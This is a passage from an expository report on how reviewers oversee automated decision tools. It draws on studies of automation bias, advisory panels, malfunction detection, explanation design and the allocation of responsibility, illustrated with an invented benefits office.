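In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) tried to keep users' trust in each tool separate by giving each tool its own voice. In a simulated smart home, 82 students set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or automatically. The automation worked perfectly in all four rooms for 12 rounds, but for the next 48 the living-room system worked only 60% of the time. Half the students heard one assistant for the whole house, and the others heard a different one for each room.

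| Trust on a scale of 0 to 100 | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust changed significantly only in the living room, whereas with one voice it changed in every room. Lopez and colleagues interpret the first result as component-specific trust and the second as system-wide trust. But with one voice, trust in the reliable rooms went up, so distrust did not spread in either group, and the study can't show that separate voices stop it from spreading. The students may have noticed how good the other rooms were once they had a bad one for comparison. The number of voices had no significant effect on how often they used the automation.

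Reviewers are sometimes right to lose trust in several tools at once. If an outdated payroll file causes one tool to raise a false flag, they have good reason to doubt every other tool that uses the file. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, the neighbouring aids were perfect, so ignoring them could only do harm. Reviewers should lose trust only in the tools that share the fault. To do that, they need to know which data each tool uses and how often each has been right.

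The office can use its own records to check whether distrust of one tool has spread to others. It can calculate each tool's agreement rate separately and see whether a reliable tool's rate falls in the weeks after another tool raises an unusual number of false flags. A fall would not prove that distrust had spread, because the mix of applications may also have changed, but it would justify checking some of the flags that reviewers rejected.

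### Advice from a panel

In the gauge experiments, each aid monitored a different gauge. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) instead had several AI advisers answer the same question. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each person 50 cases from one of three tasks: judging whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. For each case, participants answered, saw each adviser's answer with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

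The main comparison involved 260 of the participants, who had panels of one, three or five advisers. On the income task, they were right 70.6% of the time with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three. Panel size made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and participants were not significantly more accurate with five advisers than with one on any task.

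If the advisers had erred independently, a majority of three would have been right about 78% of the time and a majority of five about 84%. The participants were much less accurate than this. However, the advisers were all decision trees (simple models that apply a series of yes-or-no rules) trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped a good deal. That overlap may explain as much of the shortfall as the way participants used the advice.

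Participants were much more likely to follow a unanimous panel than a divided one, whether the panel was right or wrong. On the income task with three advisers, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the panel's correct answer 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% of the time when it split two to one. When the panel was wrong, participants whose first answer was right kept it 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% of the time against a divided one.

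In panels of five, a single dissenter made participants less likely to switch to the majority's answer. On the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the majority switched 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous, 38% when it split four to one and 21% when it split three to two. After a four-to-one split, their final answers were still more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. After a three-to-two split, their accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and their confidence fell significantly on two of the three.

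Following a unanimous panel was often reasonable, because unanimous panels were more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba think that participants were partly treating agreement as evidence and partly giving in to pressure, and quote people who describe each. In an office whose tools share errors, either tendency would lead reviewers to trust agreement too much.

The participants were not experts and faced no consequences for mistakes, so the percentages would probably differ among benefits reviewers. The researchers also did not assign the splits at random, so cases with three-to-two splits may simply have been harder. The experiments give some support for small panels and for leaving dissent visible, but none for adding advisers in the hope that reviewers will sort out more opinions.

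### Side by side, in one score or in a summary

An office can show each tool's output separately, combine the outputs into one score, or have another AI summarize them, and each method hides different information.

Showing each tool's output separately keeps the most information on the screen, but it doesn't usually show which tools depend on the same record, and the reviewer has to combine the outputs. People often do this badly. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which simple averages or majority votes usually beat people's own choices among several pieces of advice. Reviewers also weight the outputs in their own ways, and the weights aren't recorded. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people received forecasts from two AI sources. On average, they gave some weight to both and about a third of the total weight to their own first estimate.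 Two benefits reviewers could weight the same six outputs quite differently without either of them knowing.

A combined score applies the same weights to everyone, but it hides disagreement among the tools. An application with one very strong flag may get the same score as one with three weak flags, even though a reviewer should investigate them differently. The score can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose three of the 80% and 5% tools are copies of one another, and the software multiplies the odds by 16 for each flag. If all three flag an application, the software will report a 99% chance that it is unsound, when the true figure is 25%.

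One remedy is to fit the weights to past cases with a method such as logistic regression, which estimates how much each flag adds once the others are known. A tool that only copies another then adds nothing to the total. Fitting the weights requires many verified unsound applications, and the weights go out of date when the tools or the applicants change.

Someone also has to decide what the score is for. A vendor may choose weights that make its product look accurate overall, which is easy when 98% of applications are sound, while the office cares about how many entitled people it refuses. The manager in charge of the system should therefore approve the weights and the threshold for a flag, and record the reasons. If reviewers almost always follow the score, a court applying the *SCHUFA* ruling could treat the score itself as the decision.

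A summary written by a model is quick to read and can explain how the tools' outputs relate. It can also leave out the one output that disagreed, or describe a weak match too confidently. The weight each output gets depends on which points the model puts first and how strongly it words them, so nobody chooses the weights explicitly, and they may change from one case to the next. The summariser is also another tool that makes errors, and it can't find faults in records it hasn't been given.

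Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that structured summaries of the arguments on each side could reduce the effort of dealing with disagreement, although they did not test this. They also warn that filtering out too much disagreement could make people rely on the advice more than they should.

| Presentation | What it hides | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | Overlap between tools | Each reviewer, usually without recording them |
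| One combined score | Disagreement and the reasons for a flag | Whoever designs or fits the score |
| A summary written by another AI | Anything it omits or rewords | Nobody explicitly; they follow from the model and its instructions |

The invented office would probably do best to order the queue by a combined score and show the separate outputs when a reviewer opens a case. The screen could group the outputs by source, so that two flags based on the payroll record appear under one heading, with any conflicting output beside them. If the office adds a written summary, each statement in it should link to the record it describes. None of the experiments above compared these three presentations directly, so the office should test the arrangement with its own reviewers before relying on it.

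### When the tools disagree

Two tools conflict when they produce incompatible results on the same question, as when one finds undeclared income and another, checking bank statements, finds none. Many apparent conflicts are only differences in what the tools check. For example, a duplicate-claim tool that finds nothing does not contradict another tool's flag about income.

Before a reviewer spends time on a conflict between tools, the office should know how likely such cases are to be unsound. If the two hypothetical tools make independent errors, an application that one flags and the other passes has about a 6% chance of being unsound. Under the invented values used earlier, a review is worth its cost only if that chance is at least 7.5%, so it would be better to pay the claim. But if the tools share 40% of their false flags, false flags from one tool alone are less common, so the chance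 is about 10% and a review would be justified.

For conflicts that do reach a reviewer, the office could use this procedure:

1. Confirm that the tools were answering the same question about the same person and period.
2. Check that every tool had the data it needed. A tool that found no payroll record has produced no result, and the screen should not display that as a pass.
3. Trace each output to its source, and count outputs that rest on one record as a single piece of evidence.
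4. Examine the original record on the disputed point, starting with the one that would settle the matter fastest.
5. If the records settle it, decide on that basis, however many tools point the other way.
6. If they don't, ask the applicant or a specialist. The office's default applies in the meantime, and the conflict alone is not a reason to refuse.
7. Record which tool was right and why, so that the team can use the case in its next test for shared errors.

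Suppose two tools flag an applicant for undeclared income, but a third, which checks bank statements, passes her. Under a majority vote, the system would recommend refusing her claim. The reviewer then finds that both flags rest on the same payroll record, which belongs to another woman with the same name. The third tool was right, so the reviewer can approve the claim, correct the record and report the mismatch to whoever maintains the payroll link.

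## Arranging the review so that errors are caught

In the payroll example, the reviewer found the wrong record because a third tool disagreed with the two that had flagged the applicant. Without that tool, the reviewer would have seen two matching flags and no obvious reason to doubt them. The catch rate, the share of wrong tool outputs that a reviewer detects and corrects, depends heavily on how an office arranges the review.

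Because nearly all the flags in the invented office are false, a modest change in the catch rate greatly changes how many entitled people are refused. Of the 300 flagged cases that its reviewers can examine in a day, about 281 are false flags. If reviewers catch 95% of these, they wrongly refuse 14 entitled people a day, compared with 56 if they catch 80%.

### The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

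A reviewer who refuses an applicant because of an income flag, without opening the payroll record, risks an error of commission. Another reviewer might open a file because of an address flag, find that the applicant has moved, and approve the claim without checking her income because the income tool raised no flag. If she has undeclared income, the approval is an error of omission. This kind of error is harder to find later because the file has no income flag for anyone to question.

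Researchers have proposed several causes of overreliance on automation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that checking each recommendation takes effort, so people decide whether to follow a system based on a general opinion of its competence. This works well until the system makes a mistake. The system's answer can also act as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little, and they may then notice mainly the evidence that agrees with it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier studies in which complicated tasks and time pressure increased reliance on automation, and holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias.

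The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. A reviewer who rejected every flag would catch all the false ones but would never stop an unsound claim. An office therefore has to count both the wrong outputs that reviewers catch and the correct ones they reject.

### A heart-sound system that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system failing. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and used an AI system's recommendations to help classify them as normal or abnormal.

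The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Participants knew none of this in advance, and the instructions had told them that the system was 96% accurate in validation.

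Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected the second group to catch more errors.

Average accuracy with AI support fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its errors, but they were less accurate than people working unaided. In the group that judged first, unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, which suggests that wrong recommendations caused most of the decline, rather than harder recordings.

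Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy in that block equals the catch rate. Participants rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, and the group that saw the AI's answer first was right 65% of the time. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

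In the group that judged first, people's confidence in their unaided answers had fallen significantly by the third block, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. If so, telling reviewers how accurate a tool was when it was tested could make it harder for them to notice that it has since stopped working.

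The trial has several limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. Many participants were still in training, although experience made no difference to the results. They did a single task in a laboratory, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Reliability fell quickly and always in the same order, so the trial can't rule out effects of order or show how people respond to a system whose reliability fluctuates. It also can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures.

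Some of these conditions made the failure easier to notice than it would be in practice. Few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and tired doctors with other things to do would probably notice less. But real doctors also have other evidence, and its absence here may have made errors unusually hard to catch.

### Social workers who saw wrong scores

The best evidence that people do catch errors comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

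A software fault caused some of the data behind the scores to come back as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low and about 30% of the others. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have chosen well which cases to investigate.

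They were less successful with scores that were too high. They did not investigate 34% of all cases that the tool labelled as mandatory investigations, and 43% of those that it had labelled by mistake. The difference is real but fairly small, though the need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged overrides.

The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues is retrospective, and many of the scores were only slightly wrong. It also doesn't show that workers recognised which scores were wrong, because a worker who hears a caller describe a child in danger will probably investigate whatever the score is. The researchers suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that workers didn't discover it. Reviewers can apparently get individual cases right without realising that a tool is broken, so an office can't rely on them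 to report a malfunction.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years, but only for randomly selected families. The trial included 4,681 children, and the researchers used hospital records to find out what happened to them.

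Children whose families had a score available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Only the second result meets that threshold, so the findings are encouraging but not conclusive.

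The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which families to investigate, because the children they decided not to investigate had fewer harmful outcomes afterwards. They weren't following the scores, since they investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from the meetings mentioned family structure and recent changes somewhat more often when a score was available. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised each family's history and let workers give more attention to the new allegation.

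The Colorado trial provides evidence that experienced staff can benefit from a tool's output while using it as one piece of information among several. The trial didn't directly measure how often teams caught a wrong score. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, although the researchers estimate that teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done.

### Judging first

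The idea of making people reach their own answer before seeing the machine's comes from medicine. Hospitals have used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and similar interruptions, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, to make doctors think again before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues report that in earlier medical studies, using these interruptions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases beforehand.

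They then applied the idea to AI in an online experiment. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. One forcing design asked participants to choose before seeing the suggestion. Another showed it only if they clicked a button, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

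Taken together, the three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and explanation straight away, though they still accepted some. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced these errors most, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than those who don't. An office that introduces these designs should therefore expect complaints, and perhaps little improvement among the staff who need it most.

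The heart-sound trial is less favourable to judging first than the 2021 finding, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. The 2021 finding pools three designs and compares them with explained advice. Its participants were members of the public choosing ingredients, whereas those in the 2026 trial had medical training and believed the system was 96% accurate. Chance could also plausibly explain the 2026 result for the last block taken alone, since the published averages and spreads imply a difference between the groups of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 7. The trial is good evidence that judging first does not reliably protect people from a failing system, but weak evidence that it does harm.

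Writing down an answer first can also make people stubborn. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten sets of data on decisions made with AI advice. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if they were right, but switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right. Some stubbornness is useful for a reviewer handling mostly false flags, but in a hospital whose AI is usually right, it would waste much of the tool's value.

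Judging first is also difficult to arrange in a system of narrow tools. A benefits reviewer sees an application because a tool flagged it, so the reviewer knows there was a flag even if its details are hidden. The office could mix unflagged applications into the same queue, but its random sample of 15 a day would hardly change what reviewers expect. It could still ask reviewers to write down their own reading of the payroll record before they see the income tool's result. This takes extra time but may help them keep their skills.

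### Explanations

Explanations should help a reviewer who reads them critically. If a tool shows that it flagged an applicant because of a payroll entry from a town where she has never lived, the reviewer immediately knows what to check. But people often assume a system is competent because it gives an explanation, without examining what the explanation says. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which explanations left reliance on wrong answers unchanged or increased it.

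Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, tested decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text with 22 clinicians diagnosing lung conditions. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, but it did affect how long the clinicians took, how hard the work felt and how much they trusted the system. They found decision trees easiest, but trusted and liked highlighted text most.

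Accuracy averaged 97.5% when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, which left little room for any format to improve it. Every condition also included an explanation. The study therefore can't settle whether explanations help, but it shows that the format people trust most isn't necessarily the one that makes them most accurate. An office that chooses a screen by asking reviewers which they prefer could easily pick one that makes wrong outputs more convincing.

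Across the 16 versions of explained advice in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations did not consistently make people better at telling right advice from wrong. In one study, 116 dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

For a narrow tool, the most useful explanation is probably a short statement of what it compared and where each item came from, with a link to the original. A reviewer can check a statement such as "Declared income 1,300; payroll record 7,300; matched on name only", whereas a fluent paragraph about why an application looks suspicious mainly encourages them to agree.

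### Confidence displays

A confidence display can direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators as one way to help people monitor a system. In the meals experiment, however, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the simpler baseline designs, one of which showed the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. Like confidence thresholds, confidence displays don't flag errors that a tool makes confidently.

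People may also rely on the wrong number. The Colorado tool showed both a score from 1 to 20 and the probability that the child would enter foster care. A score of 20 meant a probability of 48%, and a score of 15 meant 14%. Workers knew that the probability did not rise evenly with the score, yet they appear to have discussed only the score in their meetings. Someone who hears "15 out of 20" could easily assume the risk is much higher than 14%.

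In the invented office, a flag might come with a statement such as "about 6 or 7 in 100 applications flagged by our tools turn out to be unsound". This is more useful than a vendor's claim that its tool passes 95% of sound applications. The office would have to recalculate this figure from recent investigations, or reviewers could trust an outdated number, as the participants in the heart-sound trial may have done.

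### Access to the original evidence

Among the design choices, the strongest argument is for giving reviewers access to evidence that does not pass through the tool. A reviewer who sees only the tool's output can notice that it looks odd but usually can't show that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the call and the county's records a key reason workers made good decisions despite the faulty scores. When the software wrongly counted a family's previous contacts with the county as zero, the true number was still in the database.

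In Colorado, the teams also had information that the algorithm lacked, because it did not use the current allegation. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay the original recording, but they had no patient to examine and no test results to compare it with. This difference is a likely explanation for why the social workers coped better with errors, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. For example, the social workers were making decisions about real children, and in Colorado they decided in groups.

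Reviewers need records to be easy to open, as well as permission to open them. If opening the payroll record takes three log-ins, reviewers will do it only when they already suspect a problem. The example office should show the record beside the flag, along with the applicant's letter and any evidence the tools have not processed. To prevent errors of omission, the screen should also list what the tools did not check.

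### Time for each case

Reviewers can use the original evidence only if they have time to read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention both access to the records and time to inspect them, and time pressure is a recognised cause of automation bias. In the workshops of Faas and colleagues, people had about 15 seconds per answer, which was far too little time for the work.

Extra time helps if the reviewer uses it to examine evidence, but it doesn't guarantee better checking. In the meals experiment, a forced wait of 30 seconds was one of the designs that, taken together, reduced overreliance, but a benefits reviewer who had to wait 30 seconds for every flag would probably spend the time on other work, such as answering email.

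The Colorado results suggest that some cases deserve more time than others. The tool helped mostly in complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes and those where the notes expressed uncertainty. It did not significantly change how long discussions lasted. This doesn't prove that longer discussions caused the improvement, because the difficult cases were also the ones where better decisions could prevent the most harm. But the results are a good reason not to give every case the same 12 minutes. The invented office could treat 12 minutes as an average, settle an obvious address change in four and spend 30 on a disputed income record.

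### Training on known errors

Training reviewers on the particular mistakes a tool makes gives them something to look for, whereas general warnings about automation bias are easy to forget. Before the Colorado trial, social workers studied examples in which the score should not decide the case. A child with no recorded history may receive a low score, but if the report clearly alleges sexual abuse, workers must by law investigate. A child with a long history may receive a high score even if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. When the trial ended, supervisors still remembered that the tool only summarised the family's history.

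The trial can't show how much difference this training made, because every family's case went to workers who had received it. The Allegheny workers' experience also suggests that preparation helps, since they had learned to make decisions from the raw records before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after a tool is introduced would do as well. Some participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues preferred to use what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, rather than check every answer.

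Leaving reviewers to learn a tool's mistakes from experience seems much less promising. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to decide whether to treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labelled as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered whatever their label. The doctors saw the result after each decision.

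The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled as highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at about 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the right answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors generally failed to realise it.

Following the labels also limited what the doctors could learn. If a doctor treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients, only three show what happens without treatment. Similarly, a reviewer in a benefits office who refuses nearly everyone with a certain flag never finds out how many of them were entitled to benefits. The experiment deliberately left out medical histories and other clinical information, so it probably exaggerates how badly doctors would do with real patients. Still, it shows that prompt feedback alone may not be enough.

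Someone therefore has to work out the pattern of errors and teach it. Viñas told the trade publication DHInsights (*Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence*, 2026) that training in critical thinking has reduced the tendency to see effects that aren't there. The invented office could build its training from the disputed cases in which reviewers recorded which tool was right and why. New reviewers would see mismatched names, misread payslips and back pay that looks like a salary, mixed with correct flags so that they don't learn to reject every flag.

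### Independent judgements and a tie-breaker

With all these measures, the reviewer must still decide whether to believe the tool. The hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues tested on their ten datasets, removes that decision. A person and an AI system judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides.

If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

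h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person decides correctly. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, overall accuracy is about 90%.

Real improvements were smaller, because people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult. The ten datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people and covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, news headlines, product and hotel reviews, and predictions of rearrest. On every dataset, the tree was more accurate than people advised by the AI, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

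The tree's advantage came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI correctly disagreed with the first person, the tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received its advice accepted it only 34% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people with advice. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The method makes better use of a good AI system, but it would make a failing one more harmful.

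Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by combining judgements that people had already made without AI help. In a working office, a tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and the first reviewer might take less care knowing that someone else could step in.

If the person and the AI disagree in a share d of cases, each case needs 1 + d reviews on average. Disagreement averaged about 33% across the datasets, so a 12-minute review would become 16 minutes per case, and 3,600 minutes would cover about 225 cases instead of 300. The same time would cover about 246 cases at the lowest disagreement rate, 22%, and about 201 at the highest, 49%. The tree gave better results than AI advice if the tie-breaker was of average or high ability, but worse results if the tie-breaker was weak, so an office should save its best reviewers for the disputed cases.

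In the invented office, the tree would work badly for flagged applications. The least accurate AI in the ten datasets was right in 52% of cases, whereas only 6.5% of the office's flagged applications are unsound. The tree would give each flag the same weight as a person's vote. Reviewers would correctly disagree with most of the flags, and each disagreement would require a second review.

The office does better when one reviewer examines each flagged case and can approve it alone, but needs a second reviewer's agreement to refuse it. The table compares the arrangements for all 333 cases flagged in a day. The comparison is based on the earlier invented figures, in which a reviewer correctly refuses 75% of unsound cases and wrongly refuses 5% of sound ones, and each wrong payment or wrong refusal costs 1,000. It is also based on the assumption that the two reviewers make errors independently.

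| Arrangement for flagged cases | Review minutes per day | Unsound claims stopped | Entitled people refused | Net value before reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 4,000 | 16 | 16 | 600 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 7,600 | 20 | 30 | −10,100 |
| A second reviewer must agree to a refusal | 4,400 | 12 | 1 | 11,400 |

The tree nearly doubles the number of wrong refusals because it refuses an applicant if either reviewer does. Requiring both reviewers to agree on a refusal reduces wrong refusals to about one a day and adds only about 10% to the work, since reviewers refuse few cases. It also lets four more unsound claims through each day, which would make it the wrong choice in breast screening, where a miss can be fatal.

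Two real reviewers would share some errors, especially if they had the same training. If the second repeated half of the first one's wrong refusals, about eight entitled people would still lose their benefit each day. To keep the second judgement as independent as possible, the office should hide the first reviewer's decision and mix the refused cases with approved ones, so that the second reviewer can't assume that a case was refused. Each approved case added takes another 12 minutes.

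## Assigning responsibility for the outcome

Even if the invented office requires two reviewers to agree on every refusal, on most days it will still refuse someone who is entitled to the benefit. That person will want the money and probably an explanation, and may also want whoever was at fault to face consequences.

Answerability, blame and liability for a decision may fall on different people. Someone is answerable if they have to explain the decision and respond when it is challenged, to blame if they did wrong when they could have done otherwise, and liable if they have to pay. The head of the office may have to answer for a refusal she never saw, and an insurer may have to pay for one without having done anything wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook other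 parts of responsibility, such as answerability and the duties that come with a role.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the name "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government decision when so many contribute to it in so many ways. The usual solutions were to hold the person at the top responsible for everything or to blame the organisation as a whole, but he thought both distorted what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

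In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) examines the excuses officials give, including that somebody else would have done the same thing. If that excuses one official, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nothing else been sufficient. Suppose two tools wrongly flag an applicant because of unrelated faults, and either flag alone would have led to a refusal. Each flag counts as a cause under this test, so neither vendor can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

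Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, as long as they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were probable. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options, so Thompson would ask which options they had.

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers and added three other barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits for machine learning. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without accepting liability for what it does. In a benefits office, a vendor might describe a 5% false-flag rate as normal for the technology, a clerk might tell an applicant that "the system" refused her,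 and the software licence might exclude any claim for damages.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. We hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. When a machine changes its own rules as it learns, its maker and operator may both lack that control. Society must then either give up such machines or accept the gap.

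His argument is strongest for a single error that nobody could have predicted, and weaker for a system of narrow tools that an office tests before using. Nobody may be able to say why a learned model flagged one seasonal worker, but someone can find out that it wrongly flags many others and decide whether to keep it. By Thompson's standard, knowing that such errors are likely is enough for responsibility. Many errors in these systems also don't come from learning. If a tool fetches the wrong person's payroll record, somebody probably wrote a poor matching rule.

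In a 2021 article, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, arguing that one appears only if responsibility has a single, narrow meaning. People hold one another responsible in several ways, such as asking for reasons, criticising someone's character or imposing a penalty, and usually at least one of these remains possible. His reply works well for answerability, because an office can always require someone to explain a refusal and correct it. It is less convincing about blame, because if everyone involved took reasonable care, an explanation and a payment may still leave the applicant feeling that no one has taken responsibility for what happened to her.

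John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues, in a 2022 article, that some are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. For example, two patients may need the last bed in intensive care, and whoever chooses between them may carry guilt and blame for a situation they didn't create. Delegating some of these choices to a machine could spare people that burden.

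The invented office makes this kind of choice every day when it decides which 33 flagged cases to leave unexamined. A rule that makes the choice could spare a clerk from feeling personally responsible for each applicant who waits. But the office can't examine every flagged case partly because the tools raise so many false flags, which a manager could reduce. Danaher's argument covers only unavoidable choices, and an organisation has an interest in describing its avoidable failures as unavoidable.

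### The moral crumple zone

Blame often goes to the person nearest the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

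One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding the situation. A screen that shows a missing payroll record as a pass could mislead a reviewer in a similar way.

In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. US safety investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but the criminal case left out the people who had assigned her to watch a car that usually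 needed no help.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that tools giving direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and then to miss even obvious errors. If a reviewer in a benefits office has been right to accept a tool's output for months, her failure to question it when it is wrong is a predictable effect of how the review is set up.

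### Tracing one wrongful refusal

This invented case is set in the benefits office before it required a second signature on refusals. The income tool compares an applicant's declared income of 1,300 a month with a payroll record showing 7,300. The record belongs to another woman with the same name. A reviewer refuses the application without opening the record.

The vendor's engineers knew that the tool matches people by name and postcode when a payroll file has no date of birth. Other customers had reported mix-ups, and the vendor mentioned the risk deep in the manual. The engineers could have made the tool display how it had matched the record. They owed the office a warning that reviewers would see.

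The official who sets the thresholds had recently lowered the tool's limit for flagging a difference from 500 a month to 200. She could have tested the change on past applications but didn't. The tool would have flagged the difference of 6,000 in this case under either limit, so her decision did not directly cause the refusal. But it did add false flags to the queue that the manager was responding to.

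The manager had a backlog of 660 cases and set each of his ten reviewers a quota of 45 a day, which left eight minutes for a review that should take 12. He could easily have worked that out. He could have asked for the old threshold back, paid the least suspicious claims without review, or requested more staff. He owed the reviewers enough time for the work he assigned them.

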